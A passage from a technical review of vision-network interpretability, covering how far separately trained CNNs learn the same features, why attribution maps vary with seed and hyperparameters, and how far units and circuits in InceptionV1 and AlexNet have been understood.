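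Averaging makes these correlations higher than they would be for individual networks. If the runs vary independently around a common order, a correlation of 0.88 between single networks is enough to produce 0.99 between averages of 13, though 0.88 still indicates a strong common order. This order depends on both the learning method and the data. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in a rather different order (a correlation of 0.35 with the networks). Hacohen and colleagues found no common order when the labels were random or when the images were generated striped patches from overlapping categories.

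The common order in which networks learn images is evidence about their outputs but not their features, because two networks can learn the same image equally early from different cues. It does imply that findings about which images are easy or hard for one network will largely hold for another trained on the same kind of data.

### Shared filters

The strongest evidence for universality concerns the small grids of weights inside the kernels. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained versions of VGG-11 and collected the grid for every pair of input and output channels in each layer. They then calculated the patterns that account for most of the variation among the grids, which are eigenvectors of the grids' covariance matrix. Weighted sums of a few of these patterns can approximate most of the grids.

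From the second layer onwards, nearly the same patterns appeared at every depth. They also appeared with kernels 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, and in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The researchers then built a network whose spatial filters were fixed to five of these patterns and their negatives. The network recovered most of the original accuracy, even though training adjusted only how it combined channels.

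*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* describes a related idea for depthwise convolutions, which apply one kernel to each channel without mixing channels.

This 2025 paper traces the idea to Babaiee and colleagues, who found that the trained kernels of such networks fall into a few recognisable clusters in every layer. Their "master key filters hypothesis" is that these kernels tend towards one general set, whatever the dataset, architecture or depth. To find the smallest such set, they compressed each trained 7 by 7 kernel into a single number and generated candidate kernels from that number. They then replaced the kernels of a ConvNeXt V2 network with scaled and shifted versions of the candidates, and arrived at a set of eight filters.

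Shared spatial filters reveal little about what a network recognises. Guth and Ménard found almost the same patterns in the filters of a network trained on random labels, which had only memorised its images. They also cite earlier work in which networks performed about as well when their spatial filters were left at their random initial values. Trained networks must therefore differ mostly in how they combine channels.

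These channel weights are harder to compare, because channel 12 in one network doesn't correspond to channel 12 in another. Guth and Ménard first rotated one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, applied the same rotation to the next layer's weights, and then compared the main directions in which the weights varied. Over a range of layers, these directions were similar even between networks trained on entirely different ImageNet categories, though the similarity faded towards the output. The similarity was only about 0.2 (where 1 is the most one could expect) between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels. The channel weights therefore depend on what the network learned, unlike the spatial filters. But the comparison covers the statistics of whole layers, which can match even when the two layers have no units in common.

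### Averaging two networks

If two networks had the same units in a different order, reordering one network's units to match the other's should make it possible to average their weights. Without reordering, averaging can fail even when both networks compute the same function. For example, swapping the two units in the earlier network, f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 1) + 5 · ReLU(4 − x), doesn't change its function. But averaging the parameters of the original and swapped versions gives 8 · ReLU(0.5x + 1.5), which is 12 at x = 0 instead of 20.

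Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three ways to find a good order. One matches units by their activations, another by their weights, and the slowest searches for the order that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. They then blended the two networks' weights, as Kwok and colleagues did, and measured the rise in loss, called the barrier. After reordering, two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 had no barrier. On ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier but did not remove it. In fully connected networks, the barrier disappeared only gradually during training, so the effect depends on what the networks learn. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions for which no reordering removes the barrier, though gradient descent had not produced them.

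The networks must also be unusually wide. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work on CIFAR-10 needed 32 times the usual width for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16. *Mode Combinability* (2023) notes that the original demonstrations used only layer normalisation, which rescales activations within each image instead of across a batch. Jordan and colleagues later extended the method to networks with batch normalisation or no normalisation.

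Ito and colleagues then showed that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged without reordering. The table gives the drop in accuracy at the midpoint between two networks.

| Network and width | Original order | Reordered by weights |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 16 times the usual width | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-20, 32 times the usual width | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

The values come from three pairs of networks each and vary a lot, so they do not show that reordering is harmful. Even a random order preserved high accuracy, however. A short calculation explains how this is possible. Let W_a and W_b be the weights of a layer in the two networks, and h_a and h_b the activations that reach it. If the averaged network passes on (h_a + h_b)/2, the next weighted sum is

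(W_a h_a + W_b h_b + W_a h_b + W_b h_a) / 4.

If the units match, all four terms are about equal and their sum is close to W_a h_a, as in either original network. In very wide networks, the two mixed terms are nearly zero, because each network's weights produce almost no output when applied to the other's activations. What remains is a scaled-down sum of both networks' outputs, so the averaged network behaves like an ensemble of the two. Its labels are accurate, but its probabilities need rescaling.

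Two networks can therefore be averaged successfully without having learned the same units. In the wide networks that Ito and colleagues studied, averaging works because the networks use nearly separate directions. In networks of ordinary width, where a shared set of units would be most useful to researchers, reordering the units usually leaves a barrier.

### Whether robust networks converge more

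Adversarial training might make networks more alike by ruling out many of the features they could otherwise use. It trains a network on images altered to raise its loss as much as possible, within a limit ε on the total change to each image. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks trained this way learn similar representations regardless of architecture, initial weights and other settings. If so, researchers could study one such network and apply the results to the others.

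Klabunde and colleagues tested this with up to seven CNN architectures on ImageNet, a 100-category subset of it, and CIFAR-10. They compared the last layer before the class scores using CKA and three other measures. One of these, neighbour overlap, finds the ten images most similar to a given image in each network, then divides the number of images that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. If five images appear in both lists, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

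On ImageNet, representations became more similar by all four measures as ε increased. On the other two datasets, only neighbour overlap rose significantly, so the result does not hold for image data in general.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the most robust networks agreed with each other on labels less often than standard networks did. Their lower accuracy may be part of the reason, because it leaves more room for different mistakes. For ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 62.8%. Agreement actually increased relative to the range that the accuracies allow. Lower accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, however, because replacing the final layer of each robust network with a newly trained one reduced accuracy further but increased agreement. The networks then agreed more often than standard networks did. Much of the disagreement therefore arose in the final layers, which had not converged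 on a common solution although they received similar representations.

A further test examined which parts of an image the networks use. The researchers took a photograph of one category and altered it until a network's representation of it resembled that of a target photograph from another category. The altered image contains mainly the features of the target that this network relies on. For a fish, the robust networks added fins and texture but not the dark background. Other robust networks gave such images similar labels and representations more often than standard networks did, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training thus makes networks rely on more similar features, but not to the point where one could stand in for another. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* likewise found

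 no single solution among networks trained on the same data: in this comparison, networks of the same family were much more alike than networks of different families.

### What carries over from one network to another

Separately trained networks learn the same units only in part of the first layers. An edge detector in the first layer of one AlexNet probably has a similar counterpart in the next training run, but for a unit in the fourth layer the chance is less than one in ten, even by a lenient standard. This evidence comes from small groups of older networks, so the exact percentages may not apply to other networks.

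The weaker claim that networks share directions or statistics, even where single units differ, holds further into the network. It is well supported for the first two layers, where a few units of one network can predict a unit of another, and for the channel statistics of somewhat deeper layers. The strict subspace results are evidence against it in the middle layers, but networks that differ only by a moderate amount of extra variation would also fail that test. Networks share spatial filters in nearly every layer, but these filters are too general to explain a decision.

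In layers near the output, separately trained networks represent the relations between categories similarly, but the relations between individual images much less so. High similarity in these layers is partly a result of training on the same labels, so it is weak evidence that the networks compute their outputs in the same way. An explanation of why one network confuses wolves with huskies may therefore apply to a network from another training run, but an explanation of why it misclassified a particular photograph needs to be checked again.

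## How explanations of single decisions depend on settings and seed

Retraining a network may change the attribution map for an image, which scores the importance of each pixel, even if the predicted label stays the same. How much the map changes depends on the two networks and on the method used to compute it.

### Four ways to compute a map

Let S be the score of the category that the network chose. A gradient map gives each pixel x_i the slope ∂S/∂x_i, which is how steeply the score responds to a tiny change in that pixel. Integrated gradients collect these slopes along a path from a baseline image x̄, usually black, to the actual image:

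IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i dα, with the slope taken at x̄ + α(x − x̄).

Occlusion covers one patch at a time, for example with black or blurred pixels, and records how far the score falls.

These methods can disagree even about a network with two pixels, a and b, and the score

S = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 4).

The score grows with a + b until it reaches 4 and then stays there. For the image a = 4, b = 2, the score is 6 − 2 = 4.

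| Method | Pixel a | Pixel b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Occlusion with black | 2 | 0 |

The gradient is zero because the score is flat at this point. On the path from black, both slopes are 1 for the first two thirds and 0 afterwards, so pixel a gets 4 · ⅔ and pixel b gets 2 · ⅔. These values add up to 4, the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline. Covering b doesn't change the score, because a alone brings it to 4. All three maps are correct, but they measure different things.

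Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. For each channel, it averages the slope of S over all positions and uses this average as the channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted channels and applies a ReLU. Suppose the layer has three positions, the channels are (4, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), and the average slopes are 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is (2, −2, −0.5), so the map after the ReLU is (2, 0, 0). Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they have the resolution of this layer, which in VGG-16 is a grid of 14 by 14 for an image 224 pixels wide.

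### Different evidence or an unstable method

Two networks can produce different maps because they rely on different parts of the image, but their maps can also differ when the evidence is practically the same. Suppose one network's score is x, and another's is x plus a ripple of height 0.01 that repeats every 0.01 units. The scores differ by at most 0.01, but the first network's slope is always 1, while the second's swings between about −5.3 and 7.3. Their gradient maps would look unrelated. Occlusion and integrated gradients would differ by at most 0.02, because both depend on differences between scores rather than the slope at one point.

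Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have arbitrarily different gradients, except close to the border between the categories. For example, suppose a and b are pixels between 0 and 1, and a positive score means "malignant". The first network's score is a − 0.5. The second network's score is b + 1 where a is above 0.5 and b − 2 where a is below 0.5, with a steep ramp in between. Both networks label the same images malignant, but the first one's gradient map marks only a, and the second one's marks only b, although b never affects the label.

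Some methods also give different maps for the same network and image because they depend on random samples. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's scores on randomly altered copies of the input, and SHAP estimates each pixel's average contribution over many combinations of present and missing pixels. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) repeated such explanations ten times per input for small networks trained on tables and text. The default number of samples in a common software library was too low to give consistent explanations for many of the networks, and the number needed varied between networks. A user should therefore repeat the explanation of one network before comparing two.

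Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, tried to establish that the networks, not the methods, cause the changes. They retrained networks with different seeds, data orders and dropout rates, and then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a map. If it is right with probability M, the consistency of the two networks is

1 − 2 · |M − 0.5|,

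which is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. For DenseNet-121, a CNN trained to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, consistency was 33% with SHAP and 17% with integrated gradients. On handwritten digits, it was 7% for a small CNN and 94% for a support vector machine, an older method whose training has a single best solution.

The maps can still have much in common despite these low values, because a slight difference that occurs in every map is enough for the classifier to separate two networks perfectly. Watson and colleagues also found only weak correlations (0.4 and −0.3) between consistency and two measures of explanation quality, and concluded that the inconsistency comes from the networks. The weak correlations make that plausible but don't rule out that the explanation methods contribute too.

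### Thirty thousand networks with one seed

Hyperparameters affect both the prediction and the map. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) asked whether these effects are similar. They used an existing collection of 30,000 CNNs for each of four image datasets: CIFAR-10, photographed house numbers (SVHN), handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Every network had three convolutional layers, 4,970 parameters and the same seed. The networks varied at random in optimiser, learning rate, activation function, weight decay, dropout rate, type and size of the initial weights, and share of the training data used.

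To measure the effect of a setting on one image, Karimi and colleagues compared networks that have the setting, such as Adam as the optimiser, with networks that don't, and averaged over the other settings. They measured the difference between two lists of class probabilities y and y′ as

2 − 2 · exp(−γ ‖y − y′‖²),

which is 0 for identical lists and approaches 2 for very different ones. They applied the same formula to the maps. If maps closely followed predictions, settings that changed an image's prediction a lot would also change its map a lot, and the two effects would be highly correlated. As a reference, the researchers used the prediction itself as the "explanation", which gives a correlation of 1. For gradients, SmoothGrad (an average of maps over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, the correlations were at most about 0.5.

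The correlation for gradients and integrated gradients tended to rise with the networks' accuracy but fell again among the most accurate 1%. Accurate networks make similar predictions, so changing a setting barely changes the prediction, while the maps vary about as much as they do for less accurate networks. The smaller variation in predictions can by itself weaken the correlation. Suppose that a change in the map is the sum of the change in the prediction and an unrelated change with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation of the prediction changes falls from 1 to 0.3, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.29, even though the prediction affects the map exactly as before.

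In a second test, Karimi and colleagues measured how much of the settings' influence on the map passes through the prediction. They shuffled the predictions among the networks, recomputed the maps for the shuffled predictions, and measured how much the correlation dropped. The more accurate the networks were, the further this drop fell below the drop for the reference explanation. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, hardly any of the settings' influence passed through the prediction.

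The researchers consider this undesirable because hyperparameters should not influence an explanation. But a setting can change which evidence a network uses without changing its prediction. If a network trained with one optimiser recognises a tench by its fins, and a network trained with another recognises it by the fingers holding it, accurate maps of the two should differ even though the label is the same. The study therefore shows that a map can't be treated as an explanation of the prediction alone, but it doesn't show that the maps are wrong. The networks were also small and often inaccurate. The top 1% reached 97 to 98% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 50 to 57% on CIFAR-10.

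Training choices can also change how sparse and stable saliency maps are. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes gradient-based maps sparser and more stable when noise is added to the image, but can make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Smoothing the feature maps during training restored much of the lost stability.

### Pools of a hundred networks

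Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, keeping the hyperparameters fixed within each comparison. The networks in a pool differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the images, only in the units that dropout switched off, or in all three. They repeated this with four batch sizes. Average accuracy was about 86% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on Fashion-MNIST, and hardly depended on the source of randomness. They then kept only the networks whose accuracy was within a chosen margin of the best network's, using margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

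Ambiguity among the remaining networks reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. An image is ambiguous if even one network disagrees with the others, so a typical pair disagrees on far fewer images. On CIFAR-10, pairwise disagreement is usually close to the error rate, so a typical pair would disagree on about 14% of images.

Apicella and colleagues compared two networks' maps for an image only when both networks gave it the same label. They took the highest-scoring 5, 10, 20 or 25% of the input values in each map and calculated what share the two maps had in common. They did this for gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs of each unit.

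They also trained fully connected networks on three tabular datasets, including measurements of spoken letters. Networks with different initial weights shared fewer of their top inputs, and disagreed more often on labels, than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. On images, the source of randomness made much less difference. The overlap between image maps stayed nearly the same whether they kept only the most accurate networks or allowed an accuracy gap of 3 points.

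One possible reason is that CNNs learn similar early features from any starting point. Apicella and colleagues also suggest that chance agreement is more likely on images because the top 10% contains more values, about 307 in a CIFAR-10 image but only a handful in a table row. However, two unrelated maps share 10% of these values on average in both cases. Chance could raise the overlap further only if the maps tend to favour the same area, such as the centre.

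The training settings may matter as well. The ResNets used a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times that of the fully connected networks, and took about eight times as many steps as the networks for spoken letters at the same batch size. The fully connected networks may have stayed closer to their initial weights, while the ResNets may have trained long enough for any small disturbance to have nearly its full effect, as in the experiment that changed a single weight. The study's results don't show which explanation is right, because the type of data, the architecture and the learning rate all changed together.

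### Noise from the initial weights

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much of a map is specific to one training run. They trained 30 networks with different initial weights and data orders, computed a map of the same image from each, and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ at every pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio is

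SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. Imagenette is a set of ImageNet photographs in ten easily distinguished categories.

| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Imagenette | ResNet-101, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
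| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.59 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

If the noise in different networks is independent, the cosine similarity of two maps (1 for identical maps) is about SNR² / (1 + SNR²). This similarity is only 0.26 for the gradient maps of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, and lower still for the SHAP maps. Even thirty unrelated maps with an expected value of zero would have an SNR of about 1/√30, or 0.18, because the noise doesn't cancel completely in the mean.

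Grad-CAM's lead is partly due to its final ReLU, which removes negative values and so gives maps a positive mean even if they are unrelated. For example, independent random values between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, which gives an SNR of 1.73. Woerl and colleagues also compared maps by eye and found that last-layer Grad-CAM varied less than the other methods. Some of its maps still differed enough to suggest different interpretations, but they chose these examples by hand for their large differences.

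Fixing the initial weights of ResNet-18 while varying the other random choices raised the signal-to-noise ratio of its gradient maps from 0.69 to 0.83, so the noise was still larger than the signal. In small CNNs trained on Fashion-MNIST, wider layers made the maps more consistent, while extra layers, ReLU and max-pooling made them less consistent.

Averaging the maps of n networks multiplies the SNR by √n, which is about 5.5 for 30 networks and about 7 for 50. With 30 networks, the gradient maps of ResNet-18 on Imagenette would reach an SNR of about 3.2. The average shows what networks from this training configuration tend to have in common, which helps a researcher who wants to know which parts of a tissue sample predict the course of a tumour. It still depends on the architecture and the hyperparameters, and like any single gradient map, it can miss features that matter when the score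 is saturated.

The average map can mislead someone who wants to explain the decision of one particular network. If half of the networks recognise a dog by its ears and half by its snout, the average map marks both, although no single network uses both. This problem disappears if the user deploys all the networks together and averages their scores. Because the gradient of the averaged score equals the average of the networks' gradients, the average gradient map is exactly the gradient map of the combined model. The same holds for integrated gradients and occlusion, but not for Grad-CAM. In the experiments by Black and colleagues, combining networks roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on average.

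Summaries over many images can also be more stable than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) calculates how much each image region contributes across a dataset and correlates these contributions between networks. The correlations were stable across seeds for ResNet-50 and InceptionV3.

### Maps that ignore the network

A map that stays the same after retraining may still be a poor explanation. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, gives the same result for every network because it doesn't use the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether attribution methods have the same problem. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from networks trained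 on true labels with maps from networks trained on random labels.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative slopes to zero at every ReLU, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. In the integrated gradients map of one photograph, a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was soon unrelated to the original. The bird remained visible partly because the formula multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline. For a handwritten digit on a black background, the map is zero across the background whatever the weights are, so the digit's outline always shows.

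Adebayo and colleagues also explain why edges appear in maps of untrained networks. In a single 3 by 3 convolution followed by ReLU and a sum, the slope of the sum with respect to a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform area, this pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so all pixels have the same slope. The pattern changes at an edge, which changes the slope even if the kernel is random.

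Critics dispute how much the test with random weights proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image, so the maps for a trained and a random network may both reasonably highlight it. They added shapes to images of digits and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the added shapes. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object for each network, and both maps differed from that of a random network. The evidence is mainly example maps, but it is enough to show that a method can fail the test on one task and pass it on another.

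Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. Pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps have nothing in common. An accurate map should also keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomized, since the lower layers still ignore the same parts of the image and strongly active channels are still likely to affect the output. The researchers replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the network's output fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation was clearly better than gradients and integrated gradients. But partly blurred images are unlike those the network trained on, and a different kind of replacement may give a different ranking.

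Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether random weights affect the map at all. Passing it is only a weak reason to trust a method. For example, Grad-CAM passed, but its maps had an especially weak link to the predictions in the study by Karimi and colleagues.

### What a user can conclude from one map

A map from one network describes how that network responds to one image under the operation used to make the map. With occlusion, a user can say that blurring a certain patch of a scan lowers the "malignant" score by a certain amount. A gradient map describes only the effect of very small changes to the pixels, so a low value doesn't mean that the pixel had no effect on the score, as the saturated example shows. To check whether a region highlighted by a gradient or Grad-CAM map affects the score, a user can cover it and run the network again.

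Claims about the disease need more evidence than one network's explanation. Watson and colleagues compared the SHAP maps of retrained chest X-ray networks and found that they differed in the lungs and heart as well as in the background. A doctor who sees the edge of the heart highlighted can't conclude from this that the edge is a sign of fluid in the lungs, because the map from another training run with similar accuracy may highlight something else.

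To make a claim about a training configuration, a user needs maps from several runs. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing an average map with either its standard deviation or the share of networks in which each pixel is among the most important. Even a second run can show that a highlighted region was peculiar to the first. Agreement between two runs is harder to interpret, because both networks may have learned the same shortcut from the data, such as relying on a metal marker that hospitals place beside the patient.

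## How far units and circuits have been read

An attribution map shows which pixels affected a decision, but not what the network computed from them. To explain the computation, researchers have to find out what the units respond to and how the weights combine their activations. The most detailed attempt was on InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), a CNN from 2014 trained on ImageNet. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI spent thousands of hours studying its units and traced some of them back through the weights.

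### Ten units that detect curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten units in mixed3b, which they count as the fifth layer. They concluded that each unit detects curved lines and edges of one orientation, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. Nothing in the training configuration specifies curve detection, so the claim needed strong evidence.

The researchers began with feature visualisation, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an artificial image to maximise one unit's activation. The result was always a curve, even when they also optimised for variety among the images. Because the procedure adds only what raises the activation, the curve must cause the response rather than merely accompany it. But an image made to maximise a unit's activation may not be typical of what activates it in practice.

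Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly each activated unit 379, one of the ten units. He used four groups: curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves facing another way. The patches with the strongest activations were almost all curves. But the unit outputs zero at 89% of positions and a small value at most of the others, and many of the patches with small values seemed to contain no curve.

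To judge how much the weak responses matter, the researchers multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs. For example, an activation of 100 at 5% of positions contributes 5 to the average output, while an activation of 1,000 at 0.1% contributes 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors, because a visualisation of the signals reaching the unit showed faint curves in many patches that Cammarata had labelled as having none. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the faint curves comes from the network itself.

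In further tests, the researchers rotated photographs of curves. One unit's response faded as the next unit's grew, and together the ten units covered most orientations. Simple drawings of curves raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Angles made of two straight lines had a weaker effect, which grew as the corner became rounder. But barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so even a unit whose purpose is clear can react unpredictably to small changes in the image.

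### From the weights to a hand-written copy

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe how the network builds these units. The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5 by 5 grid of weights links each of them to each of the ten. If both detect the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc, as in this simplified grid:

```
0 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 0
1 0 0 0 1
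0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

Suppose the simpler detector has an activation of 2 wherever it finds a matching piece of curve. A curve along the whole arc then adds 5 · 2 = 10 to the later unit's sum, and a shorter one covering only the middle three positions adds 6. Simpler detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the sum. The pattern of weights rotates with the unit's orientation, so someone who understands one of the ten units largely understands the others.

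Each grid in this account combines two successive sets of weights and ignores the ReLU between them. Olah and colleagues also did not know what many of the smaller weights do.

The most demanding test was to rebuild the detectors without training. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a small program that the researchers wrote to set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. In this hand-written network, which has around 50,000 parameters, edge detectors feed line detectors and small curve detectors, which feed the full curve detectors. Its units responded much like the originals to drawn curves of various radii and orientations, but they worked less well with varied colours and textures. The researchers had evidently understood the main algorithm, though not everything that makes it work on photographs. For this one family of units, they came close to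 being able to write the network directly, which Lillicrap and Kording would count as understanding it.

Deeper in the network, Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dogs' heads through four layers. Separate groups of units detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and each group suppresses the other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) reports that removing the unit for heads and necks facing right made the network misclassify animals facing right, which confirms part of this account.

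### What share of the network this covers

The ten curve detectors make up about 0.1% of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 units "quite well" and had covered about 80% of early vision. Early vision is the first five layers, which contain 1,056 units. If both figures use the same standard, the team understood about 845 units in these layers and about 2,150, or roughly a quarter, of the other 8,900.

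Most of these units were studied far less closely than the curve detectors. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sort all 1,056 units into families, but note that they had looked at many for only a few minutes. They regard some families as real groupings and others as units grouped for convenience. Many units in mixed3b detect something more complex than a simple shape or texture but less specific than an object. Some seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but also respond to many other things.

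Becoming certain of what a unit does takes a lot of work. Cammarata and colleagues grasped the basics of the curve detectors at first glance and expected to need a week to study them, but spent months. Olah wrote in 2020 that no one understood any non-trivial neural network as a whole, and proposed InceptionV1 as the obvious first target.

### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Studying thousands of units by hand is slow, and the result depends on the person doing it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the task with a collection of images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, such as colours, textures, materials, parts and objects. For each unit, the method finds the 0.5% of image positions with the highest activations. It enlarges this area to the size of the image and compares it with the area marked for each concept:

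score = area in both / area in either.

A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This limit is lenient, because two areas of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their pixels. But a much higher limit would exclude good detectors of common things. If sky fills 5% of the total area, a unit that highlights 0.5%, all of it sky, scores only 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other limits changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

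Human raters checked the labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise types of places. They first decided which units had a describable meaning, then judged descriptions of those units, some written by people and some produced by the method.

| Convolutional layer | Units with a describable meaning | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
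| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Of the 1,376 units, 882 (64%) had a describable meaning. The raters saw only the image patches that activated a unit most strongly, so they could not notice a second meaning that appears only in weaker activations. The automatic labels are less reliable than the human ones, partly because the method can choose only from its list of concepts. For instance, it matched one InceptionV1 unit best with cats, but according to *An Overview of Early Vision* the unit seems to detect whiskers pointing left.

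### Readable units and rotated axes

Single units might be readable only because almost any direction in a layer's activations is readable. Szegedy and colleagues found no difference in readability between individual units and random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues later tested this possibility by randomly rotating the 256 axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

A layer with two units illustrates the idea. Let L be the activation of a lamp detector and B that of a bed detector. A rotation by 45° replaces them with

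u = 0.71 L + 0.71 B and v = 0.71 B − 0.71 L.

Now u responds to both lamps and beds, so it has no single meaning. The next layer can still recover the lamp signal as 0.71 u − 0.71 v. In general, if f(x) is the layer's output, g is the rest of the network and Q is the rotation, then the rotated output is r = Q f(x), and g(Qᵀr) = g(f(x)), which is exactly the original answer.

After the rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. Individual units are therefore special, so it is reasonable to look for meaning in them. But a network's accuracy does not depend on its units being readable. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, froze the lower layers of a similar AlexNet and trained new upper layers on either the original or the rotated activations. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with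 the rotated ones. A designer who selects networks by accuracy alone therefore has no reason to expect readable units.

### Training settings that change the units

Bau and colleagues retrained the place-recognising AlexNet with different settings. Three runs with different initial weights reached about 50.0% accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors. Without dropout, accuracy was 49.2%, and the network had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. With batch normalisation, which rescales each channel over a batch of images, accuracy rose slightly to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell considerably. They suspect that the rescaling lets the axes rotate more easily during training.

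The training task also affects what units detect. A network that learned to colour grey photographs developed almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network to recognise places, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer still detected the same concept. One of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

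Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, measured readability without a fixed list of concepts. SemanticLens collects the image patches that activate a unit most and passes them through a second, general-purpose vision model, which turns each patch into a vector. Patches with similar content have similar vectors. The method then calculates three scores:

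- Clarity is the average similarity between a unit's patches.
- Polysemanticity is high if the patches fall into two dissimilar groups.
- Redundancy is the average similarity between each unit and the unit most like it.

In studies with more than 200 participants, the computed scores had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements. Dreyer and colleagues then trained CNNs on a subset of ImageNet and measured the last layer before the class scores. All values are percentages, but a polysemanticity of 90% does not mean that 90% of the units have several meanings.

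| Change | Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout of 40% added | VGG-13 | 41.8 → 47.1 | 83.3 → 83.7 | 81.6 → 85.1 |
| | ResNet-34 | 45.0 → 44.0 | 91.9 → 92.3 | 84.3 → 83.4 |
| Sparsity loss added | VGG-13 | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| | ResNet-34 | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
| Strong augmentation instead of none | VGG-13 | 34.3 → 42.1 | 84.6 → 83.7 | 79.3 → 81.6 |
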